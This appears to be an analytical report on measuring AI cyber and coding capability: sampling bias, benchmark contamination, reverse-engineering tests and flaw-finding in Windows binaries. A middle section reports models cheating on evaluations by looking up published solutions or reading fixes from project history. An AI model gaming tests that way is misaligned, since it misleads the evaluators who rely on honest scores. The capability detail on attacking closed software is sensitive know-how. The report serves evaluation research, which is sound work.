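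Intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the chance that a different selection of similar questions might have been easier or harder. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's overview of the publication. NIST wants evaluators to say which of the two accuracies they are estimating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27% chose at least some of their material for convenience.

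Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. For CyberGym, that might mean other memory errors in open projects, but not flaws in a firewall. A reader could easily and wrongly assume that the wider interval accounts for closed targets.

### Reweighting by type of target

If evaluators have tested some closed targets but too few, they can correct the estimate with post-stratification. They calculate the success rate for each type of target, then average the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the population instead of its share of the test.

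Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test has 180 open targets with 144 successes and 20 closed targets with 6 successes. The simple average is 150 out of 200, or 75%, with an interval from 69% to 81%. Reweighting with a closed share of 46.5% gives 56.75%, with an interval from about 47% to 67%. The new interval is wider, but it is centred on the right value.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 closed targets. Adding 1,000 open targets would only reduce the margin of error from about 9.8 to 9.4 points. Testing 100 targets of each type, which keeps the total at 200, would reduce it to about 6 points. Evaluators with only a few closed targets and a limited budget should usually spend the budget on more closed targets, unless each one costs far more than an open target.

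Reweighting needs some data from every type of system, because changing the weight on library results gives no information about firewalls. If firewalls make up 10% of the population and nobody has tested one, the true overall rate could fall anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide, even if everything else is known exactly.

The tested targets must also resemble the untested ones of the same type. If firewall makers allowed tests only on products they expected to hold up well, the tested firewalls would be unusually secure, and giving them more weight would not fix that. *Differences in General Health of Internet Users and Non-users* (Schnell, Noack and Torregroza, 2017) likewise notes that no standard weighting method removes the bias from a health survey if poor health itself keeps people from taking part.

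Bethlehem gives an example from the Dutch election of 2006. Three polls used online panels of volunteers and reweighted the answers, but their forecasts were still wrong by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats per party. A survey of 2,600 people chosen at random from the population register was wrong by less than 0.4 seats.

It can also be hard to decide what the types should be. NIST researchers examined a set of difficult science questions and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. Sorting software by how secure human experts think it is might therefore not group together targets on which AI systems perform similarly.

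### Existence, rates and inability

How much the bias matters depends on whether someone concludes from the test that an AI system can do a task at all, that it succeeds at a certain rate, or that it can't do the task.

One verified success on an open target proves that the system can do the task, even if the target was unusual and many other attempts failed. Anthropic's five hand-picked attacks are therefore good evidence of what a system can do. The check must match the claim, though. For example, retrieving the secret string in ExploitGym proves that a model got in, but not that it used the intended flaw. Proving that a system can attack closed targets requires a success on a closed target, such as the smartphone firmware that Mythos Preview broke into.

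The full error applies to claims about rates. An 80% success rate on open targets doesn't justify saying that an AI system can break into 80% of companies' software, and the formulas above show how far off that claim could be.

Claims that an AI system can't do something are the easiest to get wrong. If a system fails on all 300 open targets in a random sample, its success rate on open targets is probably below 1%. But if 46.5% of the population is closed and nobody has tested any of it, the overall rate could still be as high as 47%. Meng's formula applies to averages, so it can't be used to estimate how much better the system's best result might be on an untested target. Meng describes extending the formula to the highest value in a population as an open problem.

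Failures can also result from too small a budget of tokens (short pieces of text), so a model that fails on an open target might succeed on the same target with a larger budget. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of hacking tests in which scores kept rising as models processed more text, up to 50 million tokens. Each tenfold increase added about the same amount to the score. To make a convincing case that a model can't break into firewalls, evaluators would need to test it on a range of real firewalls and keep increasing the budget until the results stopped improving.

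## Public code and data that the model may already know

An AI system may do better on open targets than on closed ones because its model saw the open ones in training. OpenSSL's code, past flaws and fixes are all on the internet, where AI developers collect training data. Part of a high score on OpenSSL could therefore come from memory, which would not help with the hospital's firewall, because its code is not online.

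Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test of how well AI systems repair software. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the developers later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. The full set has 2,294 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that engineers screened in 2024.

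The report, the fix, its tests and the release notes are all public. They can raise a score in three ways:

- The model saw the fix in training and remembers it.
- The model doesn't remember the fix, but recognises the project and knows where things are.
- The system finds the fix during the test, either online or in files that the evaluators left within reach.

The first two are forms of contamination, meaning that a test's target or answer was in the training data. The third can happen even if the test is newer than the model.

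### Remembering the fix

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for memorised fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change after seeing a short phrase from the problem report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the correct answers, but another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published selected examples, so they show that the models had seen some of the fixes but can't be used to estimate how many.

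Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how often models remember benchmark tasks. They showed models a task's ID and a small part of the problem report, then revealed more round by round. Human experts judged whether the answers contained details the model could not have got from the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% is the stronger evidence, because the 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer might guess.

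These memories can help a model pass a task it would otherwise fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible with only the information provided. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

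Some models memorise far more than others. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has AI systems rebuild whole public programs from a specification and measures how much of the new code matches the original in runs of 12 tokens. More than half of Claude Fable 5's code matched on 30 tasks, and the highest overlap was 98%. Claude Opus 5 exceeded half on 25 tasks and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on two, while eight other models never did. An overlap of 98% is hard to explain without memorisation, although short runs can match by coincidence.

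*SWE Atlas* (2026) did a similar check on tasks that involve reorganising existing code, and found much less overlap than copying would produce. It also notes that Anthropic screened its SWE-bench results for Opus 4.7 and left out tasks the model seemed to have memorised. Evaluators therefore have to measure contamination for each model and test, and can't assume it is large just because the code is public.

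### Recognising the project

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models a problem report, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench. Problem reports often contain clues to the file's name, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. The 23-point difference is a better measure of familiarity if the reports from the other projects contain equally good clues.

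Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan ran a similar test on two Claude models in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025). The models did about three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on two other benchmarks built from popular open-source projects.

Another approach is to keep the tasks the same and disguise the project. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) replaced the file paths in 300 SWE-bench tasks with aliases. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, picked the faulty file in 62% of the tasks with the real paths and 42% with the aliases. But real file names also help people who have never seen the project. Someone looking for a fault in how a program checks usernames would start with `validators.py`. So some of the 20-point drop probably comes from losing useful information rather than from losing familiarity with the project.

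Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem more carefully. They kept the tasks and tests the same but reworded the problem reports, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code, and rewrote the parts near the fault without changing what they did. The new names still looked natural. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop (points) |
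|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures come from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so that drop is not comparable with the others. Renaming had the largest effect of the four changes, and rewording the reports had almost none. The disguised projects also took more work, mostly in navigating the code. In one Django task, the system needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

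To check whether the disguise simply made the code harder to understand, the team repeated the test on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the view that the drop on SWE-bench Verified comes from memory, but it is a small test of one model. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss here would be only about five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The best estimate from this study is that familiarity adds roughly 6 to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, though the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

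### Looking up the answer during the test

In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an analysis of how AI systems had cheated in its tests. CAISI used an AI model to search the logs and had people confirm each successful case.

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, is particularly exposed because competitors often publish their solutions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 got the answer from an online solution, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI left internet access on so the models could install software they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used it to read a newer version of the project that already contained the fix. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a project's history, but not at the fix for its own task.

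Models can also find answers without internet access. CAISI found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that the AI systems could open. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some models copied the human fix from a project's history.

Looking up answers barely affected CAISI's results on SWE-bench Verified, since two cases in 498 tasks would raise a score by at most 0.4 percentage points. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases, and that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. The models were from 2025, and GPT-5 was already better at finding answers online than o3.

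Evaluators can prevent most lookups. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hid each project's history and blocked access to GitHub. With these fixes, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own coding tool, compared with OpenAI's reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than Anthropic's figure of 53.4%. The set-ups differ in other ways, but both scores should have fallen sharply if the companies' results had depended heavily on lookups.

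Real attackers can also search the internet, so if someone has published an attack on the hospital's model of firewall, finding it is part of the threat. But a lookup makes a score misleading when that score is meant to predict how well a system finds flaws that nobody has written about.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because of contamination and partly because many of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

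In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

Contamination makes models look stronger than they are. It can also offset faulty tasks, which make models look weaker, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` will pass. If 82 of the 500 tasks are close to impossible without such knowledge, a model without it would struggle to score much above 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have come from memory.

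### SWE-bench Pro: public and private code

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. The tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, and the average fix changes 107 lines in four files.

| Set | Tasks | Codebases | Code | What Scale makes public |
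|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open | Nothing yet |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Closed, from startups | Scores only |

The open projects use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. But a licence doesn't technically prevent training, and OpenAI did find some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

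The held-out tasks are secret, but the code behind them is public. Comparing results on the public and held-out sets could therefore show whether AI companies have tuned their models to the published tasks, but not how well those models handle code they have never seen. The commercial set is the useful one for that. Scale bought some of the set's 18 codebases, gained others by acquiring companies, and got the rest from startups that Scale employees had founded.

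The 2025 scores in the next table are from Deng and colleagues, except GPT-5's public score, which is from the benchmark's results page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. (Deng and colleagues give 23.3% for GPT-5.) All of these models are now old. The newer commercial scores are from two pages that relay Scale's private leaderboard. Wombatech's page is from June 2026. The software vendor Morph's page is from later that year and has the score for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

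| Model | Year of scores | Public | Commercial | Gap (points) | Gap as share of public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 9% |
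| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 16% |

Every model does worse on the commercial set. The gaps in percentage points are at least as large as in 2025, but most are smaller as a share of the public score. The best commercial score has almost tripled, from 17.8% to 51.5%, so most of the progress on open code has carried over to closed code. Morph notes that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have no standardised public score, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

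The rankings are less stable than the overall trend. Of the three models from June 2026, GPT-5.4 has the highest public score and the lowest commercial score, and Opus 4.6 has the reverse. With only 276 commercial tasks, each commercial score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true commercial order is uncertain. Still, a company that chose GPT-5.4 for its 7-point public lead would have little reason to expect the same lead on its own code.

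Comparisons between public and proprietary tasks need to use the same set-up for both. A plain-language summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for the 2026 ICML conference gives best scores of under 45% on public tasks and under 20% on proprietary ones, suggesting a gap of around 25 points, much larger than any in the table. The public figure probably comes from newer runs with looser limits, and the proprietary figure from the original runs. Scale Labs now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public set, in runs with up to 250 turns and no spending cap, nearly 19 points above its original score on the same tasks.

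### Other explanations for the gap

The two sets differ in more than whether the model has seen the code before, so prior exposure may not explain the whole gap.

The gaps could be due to chance. If the tasks were independent random samples, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's 4.9-point gap would run from slightly below zero to about 10 points, while the interval for GPT-5's 8.2-point gap would be clearly above zero. But the tasks are not independent, because they come from only 11 public and 18 commercial codebases, and Deng and colleagues found that success rates varied widely between codebases. On some public codebases every model scored below 10%, while on others some models scored above 50%.

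If scores vary between codebases with a standard deviation of 12 points, the luck of which codebases Scale obtained could produce a gap of up to about 9 points in either direction, even if open and closed code were equally hard on average. That would cover every 2025 gap in the table. The fact that all the models show a drop does little to rule out chance, because they all worked on the same codebases, and an unusually difficult set would lower every model's score.

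The mix of programming languages also affects the average, because models generally did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript. Deng and colleagues also say that the commercial code has complex build systems and layers of dependencies, which could make it harder even for a model that had memorized neither set.

The quality of the tasks may also differ. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, concluded that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 broken. Like tasks in SWE-bench Verified, many had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could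 pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The audit covered only the public set. A moderate difference in task quality between the two sets could explain Muse Spark 1.1's whole 10-point gap. If models failed every broken task and did equally well on the rest of both sets, the gap would appear if 30% of the public tasks and 41% of the commercial ones were broken. This calculation is too simple, because models do pass some broken tasks. OpenAI cites a top public score of 80.3%, which is higher than the share of public tasks that are sound.

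The SWE-bench Pro comparison therefore can't separate familiarity from difficulty. The disguised projects of Chen and colleagues separate the two better, because the tasks stay the same. For many practical purposes, though, the cause of the gap doesn't matter. A startup that wants to predict how well an AI system will work on its code needs to know the size of the whole gap, which was between 5 and 16 points for the 2026 models. A hospital or a firewall maker has less reason to use these numbers, because its code may differ from startup code as much as startup code differs from open source.

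### Evidence that the inflation is small

If familiarity with the tests explained much of the success of AI companies' models, the models should look clearly better on the tests the companies care about most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) checked this and found only a small difference.

They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. The method assumes that a model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

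score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and the slope describes how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The zero point of the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, whose slope is set to 1. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

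They then counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major AI companies had published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's capability once from nine optimised benchmarks and once from ten others. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimised ones, which is between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. This would raise a score of 50% to 53% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 59% on one with a slope of 3. When the researchers divided the benchmarks at random instead, differences this large were fairly common, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result is compatible with no effect.

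This is good evidence against the idea that AI progress in general is an illusion created by well-known tests. It is weaker evidence about closed targets, because it compares benchmarks that companies report with benchmarks they don't, and many of the unreported ones are also public. If contamination raised scores equally on both, the comparison would not show it. An average over nine benchmarks can also hide a large effect on one of them. SWE-bench Verified fits the general scale poorly, and Claude models do better on it than their other scores predict, although Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses on coding.

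Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested open-weight models that other teams had trained specifically to do well on SWE-bench. The extra training brought little or no improvement on new tasks from Django, even though Django supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. These models were small and narrowly trained, while Ho and colleagues studied mostly general-purpose ones, so the two findings are compatible. A high SWE-bench score is weaker evidence of coding ability if the developers trained the model mainly for SWE-bench.

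### Ways to reduce the problem

Evaluators have several ways to limit the advantage of public targets, and most of them block only some of the three routes:

| Measure | Remembered fix | Recognised project | Lookup during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use tasks newer than the model | Blocks | Does not block | Does not block |
| Write new tasks for public projects and keep them private | Blocks | Does not block | Blocks |
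| Disguise names and layout | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Hide project history and cut internet access | Does not block | Does not block | Blocks |
| Use closed code | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses 100 new tasks that experts wrote for codebases they knew well, and 76 of the tasks are private. The researchers also compared the tasks with 93 public datasets to rule out accidental copies. But they selected tasks that are difficult for current models, so a low score is not by itself evidence that models depend on memory elsewhere.

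## Programs without source code: what reverse engineering tests show

In all the SWE-bench tests, including the one on startups' private code, the AI system could read the source code. Someone attacking the hospital's firewall without the source code would have to reverse engineer the binary first. In 2026 researchers built much better tests of reverse engineering. The best models of mid-2026 struggled with large, unfamiliar binaries, but GPT-6 Astra, which came soon afterwards, solved most of them.

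### What compilation removes and what protection adds

Programmers give functions and variables meaningful names, sort data into types such as dates or account records, and leave comments. A processor needs almost none of this, so when a compiler translates the code into a binary, it drops the comments and reduces the types to plain numbers and memory locations. Some names may survive in a list of symbols, but companies often delete that list before shipping the program. A compiler that optimises for speed may also merge functions and reorder steps, so the binary no longer has the original structure.

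Tools called decompilers turn a binary back into something like source code, but they can't restore information the binary no longer contains. In a conference talk on their study *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues showed a function that a decompiler had labelled `sub_2609`, with variables named `v4`, `v5` and `v6`. The function looks like meaningless arithmetic to most people, but an AI model identified it as the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, a published encryption method. A model would have much less to recognise in a company's own unpublished procedure.

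Some companies and many malware makers also protect their programs against analysis. Vals AI describes this as changes that make a program harder to inspect but leave its behaviour the same. For example, a protected program may keep its code encrypted until that code is needed, or react when someone tries to observe it running.

Vendors of closed programs differ in how much they hide. Microsoft lets anyone download many of the function names for Windows, whereas a firewall maker may remove all the names and encrypt the firmware.

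### Why earlier tests said little about real binaries

Most earlier tests used competition puzzles, tiny programs or well-known open-source projects.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine models on 88 puzzles, 27 from the picoCTF competition and 61 from a harder collection, NYU-CTF. As in Cybench, the AI system has to find a secret string in a small program, and many solutions are online. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models only the puzzle descriptions, without the programs. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the exact secret string for two of the 27 picoCTF puzzles (7.4%). No model did so for any NYU-CTF puzzle.

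Many of the picoCTF puzzles also require little reverse engineering. The AI systems used a decompiler or similar tool to examine the program's structure in only 6% of their successful runs on picoCTF, compared with 64% on NYU-CTF. A high picoCTF score is therefore very weak evidence that a system can analyze binaries.

The team then renamed the puzzles that a model had solved and ran them again. Success on NYU-CTF fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, which could mean that the models had relied on familiar names. But some of the drop would probably have occurred without any renaming, because AI systems often get different results on the same task, and the score on puzzles already solved can't rise. The samples were also small, and one model's 18.8-point drop matches three puzzles out of 16.

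Other researchers wrote their own small programs. For *CREBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 432 puzzles from 48 standard encryption methods. GPT-5.4 found the secret input in 59% of them within three attempts and scored 64 points out of 100 overall, while a team of three human experts scored 92. However, the experts worked only on 48 puzzles of the hardest type, with internet access and up to two hours for each, while the model had to stop after 30 rounds of tool use.

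Spence and colleagues report that these programs average only 526 lines, and they consider 39 of the 48 to be slight modifications of open-source code. The programs in two other tests, AgentRE-Bench and CrackMeBench, average 64 and 36 lines. A person or model can keep a whole program of that size in view at once, but not a firewall's software.

Tests built on existing projects can be much larger. ProgramBench, for example, uses binaries of open-source programs such as the database SQLite, along with their documentation. The models already know a lot about these programs, so they don't have to work out what the binary is for. *REBENCH* (2026) compiles 96 projects and measures how well models recover the names and types lost in compilation. This skill is useful, but a model can understand what a program does without recovering its original names.

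### How SRE-Bench works

SRE-Bench was designed to avoid both problems, with programs that are large and also unknown to the models. Its 19 private programs, which took experts over 5,000 hours to write, average 16.9 thousand lines and fall into five kinds:

| Kind of program | Programs | Binaries | What the AI system has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 4 | 64 | Work out a private protocol well enough to communicate with a server |
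| File format | 4 | 64 | Write a decoder for files that the program compressed |
| Game | 4 | 64 | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play |
| Imitation malware | 4 | 64 | Write a tool that undoes its effects without damaging other data |
| Firmware | 3 | 6 | Gain more and more control of an imaginary device |

Each program except the firmware comes in 16 versions. Eight are unprotected and cover every combination of three choices: whether to optimise the code, whether to remove the names, and whether to include the program's libraries in the binary. The other eight each have a different set of protections. The three firmware programs have two versions each, for a total of 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks, making 1,572 in all, and an automatic grader checks the answers.

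The 262 binaries in SRE-Bench cover only five program designs. For each design, the experts wrote separate versions in C, C++, Rust and, except for the firmware, Go. These versions don't share code, but they follow the same design. The game, for instance, behaves identically in all four languages, so a model that is bad at it will do badly on 64 binaries. As with the 18 commercial codebases in SWE-bench Pro, a margin of error that treats every item as independent would be much too narrow.

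Spence and colleagues also used AI systems to look for ways to cheat. In an early version, one AI system found a hidden game behaviour because its name appeared as readable text in the binary. The team removed the text and added a check for similar leaks.

The tasks test understanding and don't include developing attacks on real software. From a high score, the hospital's risk manager could conclude that an AI system can probably do an important early part of attacking a firewall, but not that it can complete the attack.

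### Scores and refusals

Each of the eight public models, tested with safeguards on, had the same tools and a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. Some runs produced nothing to grade because the model refused or ran out of room for text. The paper leaves these runs out of its percentages, while Vals AI counts them as failures on its results page. The last column below shows the paper's results with these runs counted as failures.

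| Model | Graded runs | Fully solved | Share of graded runs | Share of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
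| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A binary counts as "fully solved" only if the model completed all six tasks for it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 3.69 of the six tasks on its graded binaries.

The choice of method matters most for GPT-6 Astra, which has 81 ungraded runs, largely because of refusals. Its 149 successes are 82.3% of the 181 graded runs but 56.9% of all 262 binaries. If it had solved all 81 as well, the rate would be 230 out of 262, or 87.8%.

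For someone who wants to use the public model, 56.9% is the better figure, because a refusal is no help. The 82.3% figure is closer to what the model can do, but it has its own selection bias. None of the 64 game binaries or the six firmware binaries produced a graded result for Astra. In later runs without safeguards, it fully solved the games in about 68% of attempts and everything else in about 94%. The refusals therefore removed the kind of program Astra found hardest, which made its score on the rest look better.

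### Runs without safeguards or a spending limit

In the internal runs at OpenAI and Anthropic, each of the five models made four attempts at every binary at the highest effort setting.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
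| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

The one-attempt rate (pass@1) is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Astra made four attempts at each of the 262 binaries, and 922 of those 1,048 attempts succeeded. The other rate (pass@4) is the share of binaries that the model solved at least once in four attempts, which for Astra was 260 out of 262.

Comparing the two rates shows whether a model fails at random or keeps failing on the same binaries. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.8% chance of success on every attempt at every binary, it would solve about 96% of them within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, which means many of the binaries were beyond its ability. Astra's failures were mostly inconsistent. It solved 69 binaries on some attempts but not on others, and failed every attempt on only two.

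Astra's 99.2% would be hard to achieve in practice, because the private grader identified the correct answers. Without it, someone with four different answers would have to work out which one was right. This is easy for some tasks. For example, the files a working decoder produces will usually open normally. It's much harder to tell whether a clean-up tool has removed every trace of malware. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the models could choose among their own answers.

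Results also depended heavily on the effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries per attempt at the medium setting and 55.8% at the maximum, while Astra's rate rose from 52.3% at the low setting to 88.0%. Evaluators who tested Sol only at the medium setting could easily have concluded that it was almost useless for this work.

The internal tests don't isolate the effect of safeguards because they also had no budget cap and used the companies' own agent software instead of the standard tools. Any of these differences could have contributed to Sol's increase from 31.5% to 55.8%.

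### Size, familiarity, names and protection

To find out which features make a binary hard to reverse engineer, the SRE-Bench team gave two models three compression programs, each in the same eight unprotected versions. The programs were a small private one of about 1,100 lines; gzip, a widely used open-source program, with about 200 lines changed; and the large private compressor from SRE-Bench.

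| Program | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Average cost | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private program | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 |
| Slightly altered gzip | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 |
| Large private program | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 |

The small program shows that keeping a program private isn't enough to make it hard to reverse engineer, and the gzip result shows that changing a few lines of a familiar one isn't either. This is good evidence that scores on small or familiar binaries can't predict scores on large, unfamiliar ones.

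It is weaker evidence about how much familiarity matters by itself. The large private program combines six modified compression methods with a custom error-correction system, so it is probably also harder than gzip for someone who has never seen either. Separating the effects of familiarity and difficulty would require a private program as complex as gzip. The ablation also left out GPT-6 Astra.

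Removing names lowered the weaker models' scores most. The four lowest-scoring models lost 50% to 71% of their score, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%, and Astra lost essentially nothing. The weaker models seem to have relied on names to understand the programs, which Astra could do without them.

Protection had a larger effect. On otherwise identical versions of the programs, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each task it completed cost about 1.5 times as much.

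The limits on steps and time may have contributed to the large drops in the public runs. In the internal runs, which had no budget cap, Sol fully solved about 47% of the protected binaries per attempt, compared with 64% of the unprotected ones. Astra's rates were about 87% and 89%. The team used its own protections, so these results don't show how well Astra would perform against a particular commercial product.

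### Does skill with source code carry over?

Spence and colleagues conclude that success in source-code security "does not necessarily translate into effective binary analysis". The evidence for this is strong for the models of mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had presented GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 as very capable at security work with source code, but under the public conditions both failed to fully solve more than two-thirds of their graded binaries.

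The claim is much weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which is good at both kinds of work. Neither missing names nor protection made much difference to its score.

The study also can't show how much of the mid-2026 models' difficulty came from the lack of source code. Every run supplied only a binary and supporting material such as a game manual or sample files, so there are no runs with source code to compare against. Sol might have failed the same tasks even with the source code. Unclear instructions also played a part. When the researchers added one sentence explaining how they graded the malware clean-up, Claude Opus 5.5's overall one-attempt rate rose from 76.3% to 82.1%.

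The scores do limit how much source code could help. Since no model can solve more than 100% of the binaries, source code could raise Astra's internal one-attempt rate by at most 12 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit is about 44 points. To measure the actual effect, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget, both with and without the source code.

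Astra's gap, if there is one, is small for these five designs. A firewall's software may be many times larger, and finding a flaw in it is a different task from working out how a game or file format behaves.

### Finding flaws in Windows

Tests on commercial software are closer to the hospital's problem. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 closed-source targets from the core of Windows for flaws. Each model had one run per target, with a budget of 3 million output tokens and no hints about where a flaw might be. A flaw counted only if it crashed Windows when the researchers repeated the test on fresh machines.

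GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, with at least one in every target. Claude Opus 5 found 56 across nine targets, and Grok 4.7 found 25 across six. Three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. The experiments, including further runs with Sol, found 146 different flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one tested.

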